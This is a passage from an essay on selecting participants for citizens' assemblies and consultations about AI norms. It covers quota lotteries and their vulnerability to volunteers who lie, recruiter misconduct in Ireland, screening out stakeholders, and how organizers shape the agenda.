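*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of the research, describes the usual procedure. Organizers first invite a large random sample of residents. Those who accept form the pool and report traits such as age, gender, region and education. Older and better-educated people tend to accept more often, so a plain draw from the pool would overrepresent them. Organizers therefore set quotas, upper and lower limits on how many members may come from each group. They then draw the assembly at random from the combinations of people that meet every quota.

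*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member assembly for Wisconsin, which might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans, 12 to 20 undecided voters, and 30 to 36 people with a college degree. A Democrat with a degree counts toward two of these quotas, so organizers can't hold a separate draw for each group. Even determining whether a pool contains any valid assembly is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

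Organizers usually use software to draw participants. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, tested such software on data from 86 real selections, with pools of 37 to 1,727 people and assemblies of 13 to 170. Organizers also need replacements for members who drop out after the draw.

### A keen minority among the people invited

Suppose a sponsor in a country of 50 million adults wants an assembly of 100 people to advise on how chatbots should handle medical questions, and mails invitations to 30,000 adults chosen at random. One adult in a hundred belongs to a faction that wants chatbots to refuse all such questions. In an open consultation, the faction's leaders could ask all 500,000 supporters to respond. With a lottery, only about 300 of them would receive an invitation, and the rest could not take part.

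Those 300 people care far more about the subject than most. If 30% of them accept, and 3% of the other 29,700 people do, the pool has 981 people, 90 of them faction members. The faction makes up 9.2% of the pool, so a plain draw gives it about nine of the 100 seats on average, nine times its share of the population. The actual number would usually fall between four and fourteen by chance.

The faction's share is calculated the same way as in an opt-in vote, but it is smaller in the lottery because ordinary people take part at a higher rate. In the British copyright survey, about one adult in 5,000 responded. If people outside the faction took part at that rate and 30% of the faction did, the faction would supply 94% of the responses. In the lottery, it would make up only 25% of the pool even if all 300 of its invited members accepted.

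Persuading more ordinary people to accept reduces the faction's expected share of seats, but mailing more letters doesn't, because it brings in both groups in the same proportion. If 10% of ordinary people accepted instead of 3%, the faction could expect about three seats, so spending on payments, childcare and reminders also helps protect against capture. Organizers could leave the exact question out of the letter so that faction members don't know it concerns them. But an AI company's name at the top would reveal much of the topic, and people reasonably want to know what they are agreeing to discuss.

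Quotas on age or education do little to keep the faction out, since a 25-year-old member can fill a young person's seat as well as any other 25-year-old. Nine faction members can't outvote the other 91 participants, but they can try to persuade them.

### Quotas on opinions

Organizers might try asking volunteers whether they hold the faction's view and reserving exactly one of the 100 seats for people who say yes. This works if everyone answers honestly. Each of the 90 faction members then has a 1.1% chance of a seat (1/90), and each of the 891 others has an 11.1% chance (99/891).

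A faction member can therefore improve their odds of getting a seat about tenfold by saying no. If 89 of the 90 do so, they join the 891 others in the draw for 99 seats and win about nine of them, while the one honest member is sure to get the reserved seat. The organizers then believe the faction has one seat, but it has about ten, slightly more than it would have had without the quota.

People in the majority can also improve their chances of selection by lying. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a ten-member assembly on climate policy in a place where 20% of people are less concerned about climate change. Organizers reserve two seats for them, but only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned, a proportion based on a real selection. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats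 and has an 8% chance. By claiming to be less concerned, they would compete with four others for two seats and have a 40% chance. If four concerned volunteers did this, they would take, on average, one of the two reserved seats.

People who care little about climate change seldom volunteer for climate assemblies, so when an assembly reserves seats by opinion, anyone can guess that claiming indifference could improve their chances of selection. An assembly on chatbots might reserve seats for people who never use them, and an enthusiast could easily claim one by lying. Organizers can check a volunteer's age or address against documents, but not their opinions.

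Flanigan and colleagues point out that no selection method removes the incentive to lie. When the pool is skewed, organizers can make the assembly representative only by giving members of underrepresented groups a better chance of selection, so people can improve their odds by falsely claiming to belong to one.

The evidence that volunteers lie is anecdotal. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) report that, according to organizers, people who misreport usually claim to belong to more marginalized groups, lie about traits that are hard to check, and act alone. Baharav and Flanigan add that organized lying may become more common if assemblies gain political importance.

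Organizers could ask volunteers for their opinions without setting quotas based on the answers, and tell them the answers won't affect the draw. Volunteers would then have less reason to lie, and organizers could compare the pool with an address-based survey of the public. A faction that made up 1% of the public but 9% of the pool would stand out, and the sponsor could at least report the difference.

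### How a fair lottery can reward a lie

Organizers can often form an enormous number of valid assemblies from one pool of volunteers, so they need a selection rule that sets the probability of each. One widely used rule, leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The Nash rule maximizes the product of all volunteers' chances. Both rules are meant to be fair to volunteers by not leaving anyone with almost no chance of a seat.

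Flanigan and colleagues prove that under either rule a single lie can be enough to guarantee a seat, however large the pool. Their proof uses a pool that lacks one combination of traits. The example below has the same structure.

An assembly of ten must have five chatbot users and five nonusers, and also five people who want strict rules for chatbots and five who want loose ones. The pool has 100 people:

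- 20 users who want loose rules
- 20 nonusers who want strict rules
- 60 users who want strict rules

The 60 users who want strict rules have no chance of being selected. Seating one of them would upset the balance unless a nonuser who wants loose rules joined as well, and the pool has no such person. Every valid assembly therefore consists of five people from each of the two smaller groups.

Now one of the 60 falsely claims to be a nonuser who wants loose rules. An assembly can include one of the other 59 only if it also includes the liar. Those 59 people have the lowest chances in the pool, and the only way to raise their chances is to seat the liar more often. Under leximin, the liar's chance of a seat therefore rises from zero to 100%, and each of the other 59 has a chance of 1 in 59. The Nash rule leads to the same result.

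A larger pool with the same proportions doesn't solve the problem, because the 59 become 599 or 5,999 and still depend on the liar. Several people can also lie together, and in the worst case a coalition smaller than half the assembly can take one seat from another group for each of its members.

This pool is an extreme case, but Flanigan and colleagues also found the weakness in data from real selections. Leximin and Nash remained vulnerable to a volunteer who lied about a single trait, even after the researchers duplicated the pools many times to imitate larger ones. A liar could improve their odds of selection without studying the software, by claiming the scarcest value of every trait.

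### Selection rules that resist lying

Liars gain most when a rule allows some people a very high chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues therefore studied rules that penalize high chances. The strictest of these in effect makes the largest chance in the pool as small as possible. In the example, it would seat the liar about 24% of the time in a pool of 100 and 2.5% in a pool of 1,000. They prove that no rule of the kind they study can reduce a liar's gain faster as the pool grows.

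A rule based only on the largest chance of selection can leave some volunteers with no chance at all, as it did in eight of the nine real pools that Baharav and Flanigan examined.

Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise, which they call Goldilocks because it avoids chances that are too high or too low. It gives each possible lottery a score:

largest chance / average chance + average chance / smallest chance

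The average chance is the number of seats divided by the size of the pool. If everyone has the same chance, the score is 1 + 1 = 2, the lowest possible. Quotas usually make equal chances impossible, so the software looks for the lottery with the lowest score the quotas allow. In the example with a pool of 1,000, the average chance is 1%. Seating the liar every time would give a score of about 106, because the liar's chance would be 100 times the average. Seating the liar 24% of the time gives the minimum score, about 49.

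De Azevedo and Gölz instead make every valid assembly equally likely. This is the maximum-entropy rule, where entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. The rule is easy to explain to the public. Organizers draw the required number of names at random, and if the group doesn't meet the quotas, they put the names back and draw again. Drawing this way would take far too long for a real assembly, so their program counts valid combinations and uses the counts to speed up the search. It could draw an assembly in 78 of the 86 real selections. The eight failures all had many quotas.

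The table gives the liar's chance of a seat in the example under each rule. The last column gives the chances of the 599 honest users who want strict rules, in a pool of 1,000 where the average chance is 1 in 100.

| Selection rule | Liar's chance, pool of 100 | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 10,000 | Lowest honest chance, pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin or Nash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 in 599 |
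| Maximum entropy | 85% | 28% | 4% | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Goldilocks | 77% | 24% | 8% | about 1 in 2,400 |
| Smallest possible largest chance | 24% | 2.5% | 0.25% | about 1 in 24,000 |

The rules differ less on real data. De Azevedo and Gölz compared them on 47 selections. The lowest chance of selection in the pool averaged 8.0% under leximin, 7.7% under Goldilocks and 3.4% under maximum entropy. The highest averaged 97.5%, 95.8% and 90.9%. On these figures, an organizer most worried about excluding volunteers would prefer Goldilocks to maximum entropy, while one most worried about liars has some reason to prefer maximum entropy.

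### What the guarantees assume

These papers measure manipulation by a coalition of liars in three ways:

- **Internal:** how much the coalition can raise the chance of one of its own members.
- **External:** how much it can lower the chance of somebody outside it.
- **Composition:** how many extra seats, on average, it can win for people who truly have some trait, at the expense of others.

An individual who only wants to take part cares about the internal measure. An interest group would care more about composition, because it wants as many sympathetic members as possible and may not mind who they are.

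Baharav and Flanigan prove that under Goldilocks, a coalition of *c* people in a pool of *n* can raise a member's chance of selection by at most about √*c*/*n*, up to a constant factor, if the pool has many volunteers of every type. Under leximin and Nash, the gain can be as large as about *c*/*n*. If a tenth of the pool lies, *c*/*n* stays at 10% as the pool grows, but √*c*/*n* falls from 1% in a pool of 1,000 to 0.1% in a pool of 100,000. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that under maximum entropy, the internal and external measures both shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, while the composition measure shrinks toward the gap between the quotas' upper and lower limits.

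Some of the assumptions behind these results make the guarantees stronger. The researchers assume that lying has no downside and that liars choose the best possible lies using knowledge of the selection rule and everyone's true traits, which few real liars would have.

The assumptions about the pool are harder to meet. Baharav and Flanigan assume that every honest volunteer fits into at least one valid assembly. In the chatbot example, 60 people had no chance before anyone lied, so the theorem does not cover it, although Goldilocks still beats leximin there. Baharav and Flanigan also assume that each combination of traits in the pool belongs to more people than there are seats, and that the coalition is no larger than the surplus. A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, and de Azevedo and Gölz note that pools with many quotas contain few people who match on every trait. For such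 pools, the support for Goldilocks comes from tests, not from the theorem.

De Azevedo and Gölz need a weaker condition, that a few combinations of traits each make up a fixed share of the pool and that organizers can fill a whole assembly from them. But the hidden constant in their result grows exponentially with the number of seats. For ten seats and combinations that each make up a fifth of the pool, the limit in their proof drops below 100% only when the pool exceeds about 98 million people. The theorem alone therefore gives no useful limit for a pool of ordinary size, although the rule does far better in the example, where the liar has a 28% chance in a pool of 1,000.

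In tests on nine real pools, Goldilocks kept both the highest and lowest chances of selection within 10% of the best possible values in seven. In four of the nine, however, the quotas guaranteed someone a seat under any rule. De Azevedo and Gölz found the same thing more widely, with a highest chance of 100% in the median selection under every rule they compared. This happens when the quotas require every available person with some scarce trait. A volunteer who guesses that trait and claims it will have a good chance of selection under any rule.

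Organizers can therefore do as much to counter lying by changing the pool and the quotas as by changing the software. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that doubling the usual pool size would substantially reduce what liars can gain, at least under rules that limit high chances of selection. They also suggest dropping quotas on the traits where volunteers differ most from the population. That helps against lying, but assemblies often need quotas most for those traits. A reasonable compromise is to keep strict quotas for traits that organizers can verify and avoid them for opinions.

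### The Irish recruiter

All of this assumes that people entered the draw honestly. A failure in Ireland shows how a recruiter can undermine the process even if no volunteer lies.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizen members and a chairperson. Its best-known recommendation was to repeal the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved repeal in a 2018 referendum. The polling company RED C recruited the members by sending interviewers door to door in assigned areas to sign up people who fitted the required profile, rather than by sending letters and drawing from a pool.

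In February 2018 the assembly disclosed that one interviewer had found seven replacement members in another way. According to its *Statement from the Citizens Assembly*, the interviewer had phoned them after friends and family suggested them. Newstalk quotes RED C as saying that the interviewer had asked family and friends whether they knew anyone who fitted the criteria. Two of the seven came from Dublin, three from Cork, and one each from Wexford and Louth, so a check on where members lived would have found nothing unusual.

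RTÉ's *Red C suspends Citizens' Assembly recruiter* reports that the company apologized and that the seven had attended only one weekend, on 13 and 14 January 2018, when the assembly discussed how the country holds referendums. They had no part in the recommendation on abortion, and the chair, Mary Laffoy, was satisfied that the lapse had not affected the assembly's work. Nobody has shown that the seven shared a view or that the interviewer wanted a particular result.

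The lapse still damaged the assembly. The Pro Life Campaign said the lapse put a "question mark" over whether the government should hold the abortion referendum at all (Irish Examiner, *Citizens’ Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report*, 2018). RED C replied that the incident was isolated and that it had recruited all earlier members properly. This may well be right, but the assurance came from the company's audit of its own work, so opponents of the assembly had little reason to accept it.

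The search for replacements had put interviewers under pressure. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* lists 53 replacements after the first meeting in October 2016, more than half the number of seats. RTÉ reports that the assembly had agreed to higher pay for interviewers in December 2017 because the search was late and complicated. An interviewer who has to find people with particular traits over Christmas, for extra pay, has an obvious reason to phone acquaintances.

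Ireland changed its recruitment procedure for the next assembly, on gender equality. The Citizens' Assembly accepted no direct applications, barred interviewers from recruiting friends or family members together, and introduced a two-stage check that each member was eligible and had been recruited through the proper procedure. A checker who asks members how the interviewer first contacted them could have caught the 2018 case in a few minutes. This works best if the checker does not work for the recruitment company.

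### Dropouts and alternates

Ireland's large number of replacements reflects a problem all assemblies face. Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members withdraw or don't turn up. Assos and colleagues examined dropout rates in 25 assemblies, 22 in Canada and three in the United States. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at higher rates. An assembly that met every quota at the draw can therefore miss several by its first meeting.

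Some organizers prepare for this by choosing a complete second assembly as alternates and paying them to attend the first day. Others invite extra people from groups whose members they expect to lose. Either way, they must choose the additional people before they know who will be missing.

Assos and colleagues offer a more systematic method. They use records of past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out, and simulate many possible sets of dropouts. An optimization program then picks the alternates who, on average, would best restore the quotas. In tests on data from real assemblies, this gave better representation than current methods and needed fewer alternates. But the method treats dropouts as independent, and a storm or a confusing email can keep many members away at once.

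Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, allow for such shared causes and for errors in the estimates. Their method selects a somewhat larger group that should remain balanced under the worst pattern of dropouts within a margin the organizer chooses. This would also give some protection against a coordinated withdrawal. They found that preparing for much worse dropouts than occur tends to give poorer results than preparing for too few.

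They also note that the method of Assos and colleagues often gives some people in the pool a 100% chance of selection, because the program always returns the single best set. Their own method keeps everyone's chance between a minimum and a maximum. Without such limits, an organizer who runs a careful lottery for the main draw could lose much of its benefit when choosing the alternates.

Dropouts probably help a faction too. Suppose all nine of its members attend and 18 of the 91 others don't. If nobody replaces the missing members, the faction has 9 of 82 seats, or 11%. If organizers fill the vacancies at random from the rest of the pool, where 9% of volunteers belong to the faction, it gains one or two members and again has about 11%. This small gain depends on the assumption that faction members attend more reliably than others. The dropout records can't confirm that, because they cover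 demographic groups and not opinions, but people with a cause seem less likely to miss the first meeting.

### What publishing the lottery adds

Organizers can let the public check the final draw. In the method that Baharav and Flanigan describe, software produces a list of 1,000 valid assemblies, possibly with repeats. Organizers publish the list before the draw, with code numbers in place of names. They then pick a number from 000 to 999 in public, for example by drawing three numbered balls.

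Volunteers can work out their chance of being selected by counting the assemblies that include them. Someone in 80 of the 1,000 assemblies has an 8% chance. Anyone watching the draw can see that the organizers did not pick the winning assembly at the last moment. In tests on real pools, cutting a Goldilocks lottery down to 1,000 assemblies hardly changed the largest and smallest selection chances.

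Maximum entropy is harder to publish because it spreads the probability over far more assemblies than anyone could list. De Azevedo and Gölz suggest publishing a random sample of them. With 10,000 assemblies and a pool of 1,000, there is at least a 99% probability that every person's published chance is within about 2.5 percentage points of the true one. An error of that size is small for somebody with a 40% chance but serious for somebody with a 3% chance.

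Organizers could also cheat by generating many lists and publishing the one that suits them, for instance one in which a troublesome volunteer rarely appears. To rule this out, they can publish the software and the pool's anonymized data. They should also commit in advance to starting the program from a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a state lottery on a later date. Anyone could then rerun the program and get the same list.

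People watching the public draw cannot check the earlier steps. The seven Irish replacements and the 89 faction members who denied their views would all have appeared as ordinary code numbers. Organizers who want to show that the pool is sound also have to publish how they chose the addresses, how many people accepted in each area, and what an outside checker found when contacting a sample of volunteers.

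Publishing the quotas too early can help volunteers who lie about which groups they belong to. Flanigan and colleagues note that volunteers could already work out which groups are likely to be scarce by comparing census figures with the makeup of past pools. Organizers can at least withhold the quotas until sign-up closes. If they lodge the quotas with an outside party before mailing the invitations and publish them after sign-up, the public can confirm that nobody changed them after seeing who had volunteered.

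## Screening out people with a stake

Organizers usually turn some people away, whether they buy a survey sample or draw an assembly by lot. *Democratic inputs to AI*, OpenAI's call for proposals on public consultation, lists poorly informed participants and manipulation by special interest groups among the things that can undermine a democratic process. Organizers use entry questions to try to deal with both. Some are about stakes, such as a job at an AI company or work for a lobbying group, and others test whether people know enough about AI to take part. Organizers may also add checks on attention and honesty like those that survey suppliers use. Screening out people with a stake conflicts with selecting for knowledge, because people with a stake in AI often know the most about it.

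### Entry questions in AI consultations and assemblies

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a vote on principles in 2023 and screened potential participants for familiarity with AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the two screening questions. The first asked what people had discussed with friends or family in the past month: the economy, generative AI or ChatGPT, TikTok, the 2024 elections or none of these. The second asked which topics they had read news articles about in the past four months, and listed AI alongside food, the US economy, social media and music. Only people who chose AI both times could take part.

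Someone who just wants the fee can't tell which answers to these questions qualify, and a person choosing one option at random for each would pass only once in 30 attempts (1/5 × 1/6). But if the form accepted several answers at once, anyone who ticked every topic would have passed.

Huang and colleagues added the screen because pilots without it drew more spam, even when they tried to educate participants about the subject. They assumed that it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screening questions required more than that, and many people who had heard of ChatGPT had presumably not both read and talked about it recently. The paper does not report how many people failed the screen. The 1,002 participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but by design they followed AI more closely than the general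 population.

Neither question asked whether people had a stake, so an AI company's lobbyist or the organizer of an artists' campaign would have been more likely to pass than most people. Suppose that 1% of a survey panel campaigns on AI, and that all of these campaigners follow the subject but only 25% of the other panelists do. A screen that admits only people who follow the subject would raise the campaigners' share from 1% of the panel to 3.9% of those eligible (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25)).

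Other AI consultations have used different criteria to choose participants. For Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries and asked whether they wanted to join. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) mentions no screening for a stake in the topic or familiarity with it. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI acknowledges that this and other criteria biased the selection.

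*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two English citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, in which 36 people considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. The organizers chose the jurors from 451 applicants and phoned those on the shortlist to rule out substantial expertise and any "special or conflicting interest". They also tried to match the jurors' comfort with automated decisions to a national survey, so they excluded people with a stake while keeping a spread of opinions.

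*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a jury that excluded clinicians, people directly involved in developing or implementing AI, and people who could not speak English in a group. The 6,000 invitations produced 109 eligible replies and 30 jurors.

General assemblies tend to exclude people by role. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly generally excludes elected politicians and registered lobbyists. According to the Electoral Reform Society's *Background on Citizens’ Assemblies*, Scotland's assembly barred politicians, party staff, public appointees and senior officials, as well as representatives and officials of relevant advocacy groups. Under that wording, an ordinary member of an advocacy group could still take part.

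### How a screen can change the result

Nobody appears to have run the same AI consultation with and without a screen, but Meta's forum gives some idea of what a familiarity screen would remove. About 60% of its participants had already used ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues found that users and nonusers mostly agreed, but where they differed, nonusers were generally more cautious and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. After the discussions, both groups had generally moved toward each other. A sponsor that admitted only users would have started with a more permissive group and lost any influence the nonusers had on that shift.

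Screening for stakes can matter just as much. Suppose that a sponsor asks 1,000 people whether a chatbot should refuse to imitate living authors:

- 100 earn money from creative work, and 90 of them say yes.
- 100 rely on chatbots in their jobs, and 20 of them say yes.
- 800 do neither, and 400 of them say yes.

In total, 510 people (51%) want the rule. If the sponsor excludes the creative workers, support falls to 420 out of 900, or 47%. If it excludes the people who rely on chatbots at work, support rises to 490 out of 900, or 54%. Both groups have a financial interest in the answer, so the sponsor could defend either exclusion. An outsider who saw only the final figure would not know that the entry question had decided which side won.

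### Jurors and judges of their own case

Supporters of screening often compare it to jury selection. A court would not knowingly seat a juror who works for the defendant, even an honest one, because the other side would have no reason to accept the verdict. Similarly, people with little to gain can judge between artists and AI companies more credibly than either side can.

Hendriks (2002), in *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups*, gives another reason to screen out people with a stake. Deliberation requires people who are willing to change their minds, and representatives of an interest group are unlikely to abandon its official position. A campaign's spokesperson who was persuaded by the other side would have to justify the change to their employer.

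The comparison with a trial has limits. A judge can find out who is connected to the named parties in a trial, but a norm on how chatbots discuss medicine affects patients, doctors, insurers and almost anyone with a phone. Lawyers for both sides in an American trial can also object to jurors. A company that writes the entry questions for a consultation on its own product has no opposing lawyer, but it could give outside groups a similar role by publishing draft questions and inviting objections.

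The strongest argument against screening is that people with a stake often know the most about the harm. Huang and colleagues themselves note that people who suffer disproportionate harm are well placed to recognize it. A blind user knows when a chatbot's answer makes no sense through a screen reader, and an illustrator may be the first to notice imitations of their work. One of the English juries' four scenarios was about kidney transplants, yet a ban on special interests, read strictly, would have excluded anyone waiting for a kidney. The Australian jury made recommendations about training clinicians but had no clinicians among its members.

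Excluding everyone who works in AI is especially crude because it treats executives who own shares in an AI company the same as the raters whom Huang and colleagues hired through the Surge AI platform, for at least $15.50 an hour, to compare chatbots. Executives can usually reach the people who draft the norms, but the raters probably can't, so they lose more by being excluded from the consultation.

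### Hidden stakes and the cost of checking

A screen for stakes catches only the people who admit to having one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 volunteers have a disqualifying stake and 15 of them say so. The screen removes those 15 but keeps the five who were willing to mislead the organizers. It may even do harm, because the sponsor can now announce that nobody with a stake took part.

Payment also gives people without an agenda a reason to lie. The English jurors received £500 and the Australian jurors $1,015, which is a lot to lose by answering one screening question truthfully.

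Organizers can check answers only if they know who gave them. Huang and colleagues identified participants by random codes and collected no names, to protect their privacy, so they could not have verified an employer even if they had asked for one. Some criteria are also harder to check than others. Organizers can compare the names of the people they have selected with public lists of politicians and registered lobbyists. To confirm an ordinary job, they have to ask for documents or search online profiles. Confirming a disability or a past injury could mean asking for medical records, which is too intrusive for a consultation on chatbots.

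An outside body could run the checks and tell the company only whether each person passed, so the company would never learn who held which opinion of its products. For an assembly, the body could check only the hundred or so people drawn from the pool. Rules based on public roles, like Ireland's and Scotland's, need the least personal information, but they miss lobbyists who never registered.

Screening people at entry also misses pressure that begins later. The Citizens' Assembly automatically excludes from its proceedings any person or organization that tries to influence a member privately. This rule only deters groups that want to be heard, which is one reason to let them present their views to the assembly.

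### Exclude, seat or hear

Organizers can leave stakeholders out entirely, give them a fixed share of the seats, or hear them as witnesses who have no vote.

Excluding people with a stake protects the discussion but can make the result less influential. The citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia and Ontario excluded politicians and did not invite them to speak. *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the major parties stayed silent during the referendum campaigns, and that neither reform succeeded. An AI company's product teams could likewise ignore an assembly's recommendations if they had played no part in it.

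Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 gave politicians a fixed share of the seats, with 33 politicians joining 66 randomly selected citizens and a chair. Farrell and colleagues found no evidence that the politicians dominated the discussions. The politicians leaned slightly liberal, which seems to have had little effect on the outcomes, except perhaps on electoral reform. As precautions, the convention used trained facilitators, changing table groups and secret ballots. But the parties chose their own members, so a determined faction could have placed its people in the convention.

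A British experiment in 2015 was less encouraging. It compared an assembly of citizens only with one that included politicians. Citizens in the mixed group were more likely to feel that some members dominated, and they mostly meant the politicians. In *Democracy Matters*, Flinders, Ghose and colleagues (2016) concluded that including politicians lowers the quality of deliberation, at least in the short term. There was only one assembly of each kind, and they met in different cities, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Each also lasted only two weekends, which gave the citizens less time to gain confidence than their Irish counterparts had.

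Seated stakeholders can also change the vote by voting together. If they hold a share *k* of the seats, a proposal they all support needs the votes of only (½ − *k*)/(1 − *k*) of the other members to reach half the total. A proposal they all oppose needs ½/(1 − *k*). These thresholds are 25% and 75% if stakeholders hold a third of the seats, as in Ireland, and 44% and 56% if they hold a tenth. Politicians from rival parties rarely vote as a bloc, but artists voting on a rule about imitation might. Organizers can seat opposing interests in equal numbers, or publish the other members' votes separately.

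Hearing stakeholders as witnesses avoids this problem but requires them to turn up. In 2001 a jury of 11 citizens in Sydney considered whether New South Wales should require a deposit on drink containers. Beverage and packaging groups opposed the idea, lobbied ministers against the process, and withdrew a week before the jury met. The organizers then barred the remaining interest groups, including environmental ones, to keep the evidence balanced. Officials and academics presented the arguments instead, and the jurors were frustrated that they could not question the groups directly.

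Hendriks, who managed the research that included the jury, writes that the organizers had no other choice. Still, their decision let the side that disliked the process keep its opponents from being heard too. Organizers could announce in advance that if a group withdraws, an independent person will present its published case and the other witnesses will still appear. That would be less balanced than a full hearing, but a group would gain much less by leaving. The industry groups may also have misjudged the jury, since many of its members were in business and took commercial concerns into account.

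The wider research does not clearly favor any design. *When the forum meets interest politics* (Hendriks 2006) examined four cases in which interest groups' responses ranged from cooperation to disruption. Groups were most likely to support a forum when they had something to gain from arguing in public. *Turning up the Heat* (Hendriks, Dryzek and Hunold 2007) compared German forums of ordinary citizens with forums of stakeholders. The citizens' forums deliberated well but sometimes lacked outside legitimacy and influence on policy. The stakeholder forums unexpectedly had serious problems with legitimacy and influence too, so including interested parties does not guarantee that people will accept the result.

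For AI behavior norms, the choice should depend on what the stakeholders can contribute:

| Design | Suitable question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Should a chatbot favor its developer's own products? | A few companies have most of the money at stake and can submit the relevant facts in writing |
| Seat in fixed proportion | How should a chatbot adapt its answers for disabled users? | People with direct experience can correct mistakes while the group drafts its recommendations |
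| Hear as witnesses | Should a chatbot refuse to imitate living authors? | Organized groups on both sides have useful evidence but fixed positions |

Volunteers could lie to get one of the seats reserved for disabled users, just as they could lie about their views under quotas on opinions. Recruiting more disabled volunteers would make lying less rewarding.

Sponsors can also involve stakeholders at a different stage. Hendriks describes a model by the sociologist Ortwin Renn in which interest groups first set out the values and criteria a policy should meet, experts then assess how the options perform, and randomly selected citizens evaluate the options and design the policy. For the rule on imitation, authors and AI companies would say what a good rule must achieve, engineers would explain how reliably a model can recognize a living author's style, and a randomly selected group would decide.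 Interested parties would have influence without a vote, but the sponsor would still choose which of them to invite.

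## Setting the question, the briefing, the experts and the facilitators

Even when a lottery produces a group that matches the population on every quota and includes no lobbyists, the group can still recommend what somebody else wanted. Other people set the question and the options, prepare the briefing materials, choose the experts, and often write the first draft of the group's conclusions. A handful of organizers make these choices, so an interest group that can't get its supporters selected may find it easier to influence the organizers.

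The main AI example is the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for a user, for example by making a booking or a payment. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, and 503 people in India and the United States took part in November 2025. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the forum as a deliberative poll, the format that Meta's Community Forums used, in which organizers survey participants before and after the event to see how their opinions change.

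The French Citizens' Convention for Climate left a much fuller record of disputes. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 citizens chosen by lot met for seven three-day sessions to propose ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had announced the convention after the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax. A 17-member governance committee ran it.

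Neither of the two detailed accounts of the Citizens' Convention on Climate is fully independent. *“Co-construction” in Deliberative Democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) draws on the work of 30 researchers who watched the sessions, but one of its authors sat on the governance committee. Two of the organizers wrote Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention*. Terra Nova is a French think tank, and the convention listed its director, Thierry Pech, as a co-president of the governance committee.

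### The scope of the question

According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the forum's guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will release agents. A participant who thinks companies should wait can say so in the discussion, but that view does not answer either question.

The companies had commercial reasons for consulting the public. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the event would improve "product market fit", build trust and legitimacy with users, and help the companies develop industry standards. None of this is improper, but a company that wants to know which features people will accept asks different questions from a regulator deciding which ones to forbid.

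The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the forum, ran a parallel survey that shows what else the forum could have discussed. It questioned more than 1,000 people in several regions of the world and passed on its findings. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that three-quarters of respondents considered automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI very important, most placed the main responsibility on the companies that build the systems, and nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. Stanford and Meta did not include refunds or responsibility among the findings they chose to highlight. Their summaries concentrate on user approval, disclosure, cultural adaptation and public education, which cost a company much less.

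In France, the prime minister's mandate covered cutting emissions but not adapting to a warmer climate, and it treated human-caused warming as established. The organizers therefore did not invite climate skeptics to present their views, which is easy to defend because it kept out false claims.

The governance committee's choices were more disputable. It divided the members at random into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. These themes mostly concern energy use, so the convention largely ignored how France should produce its energy, including the role of nuclear power. Giraudet and colleagues report that the committee considered the nuclear question settled because nuclear plants already keep French emissions fairly low. Terra Nova explains that the five themes matched the main sources of emissions and let members draw on their daily lives. That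 is a good reason for choosing the themes, but it does not explain why the 150 citizens could not decide for themselves whether the nuclear question was settled.

The members did remove one subject the organizers had planned to include. At the first session, 72 of 136 survey respondents supported raising the carbon tax. At the second, three invited speakers presented the tax as a major tool against global warming and suggested ways to make it fairer. A few members interrupted angrily, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures on the tax, and the convention never returned to the subject. At the last session, 57% of the 105 people who voted supported waiting five years before even discussing an increase.

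The organizers cite this episode as evidence that the members could not be manipulated. It shows that the members could defy the experts and the committee. But a few angry colleagues were enough to end the discussion, even though about half of the members surveyed had been open to the idea.

### The list of options

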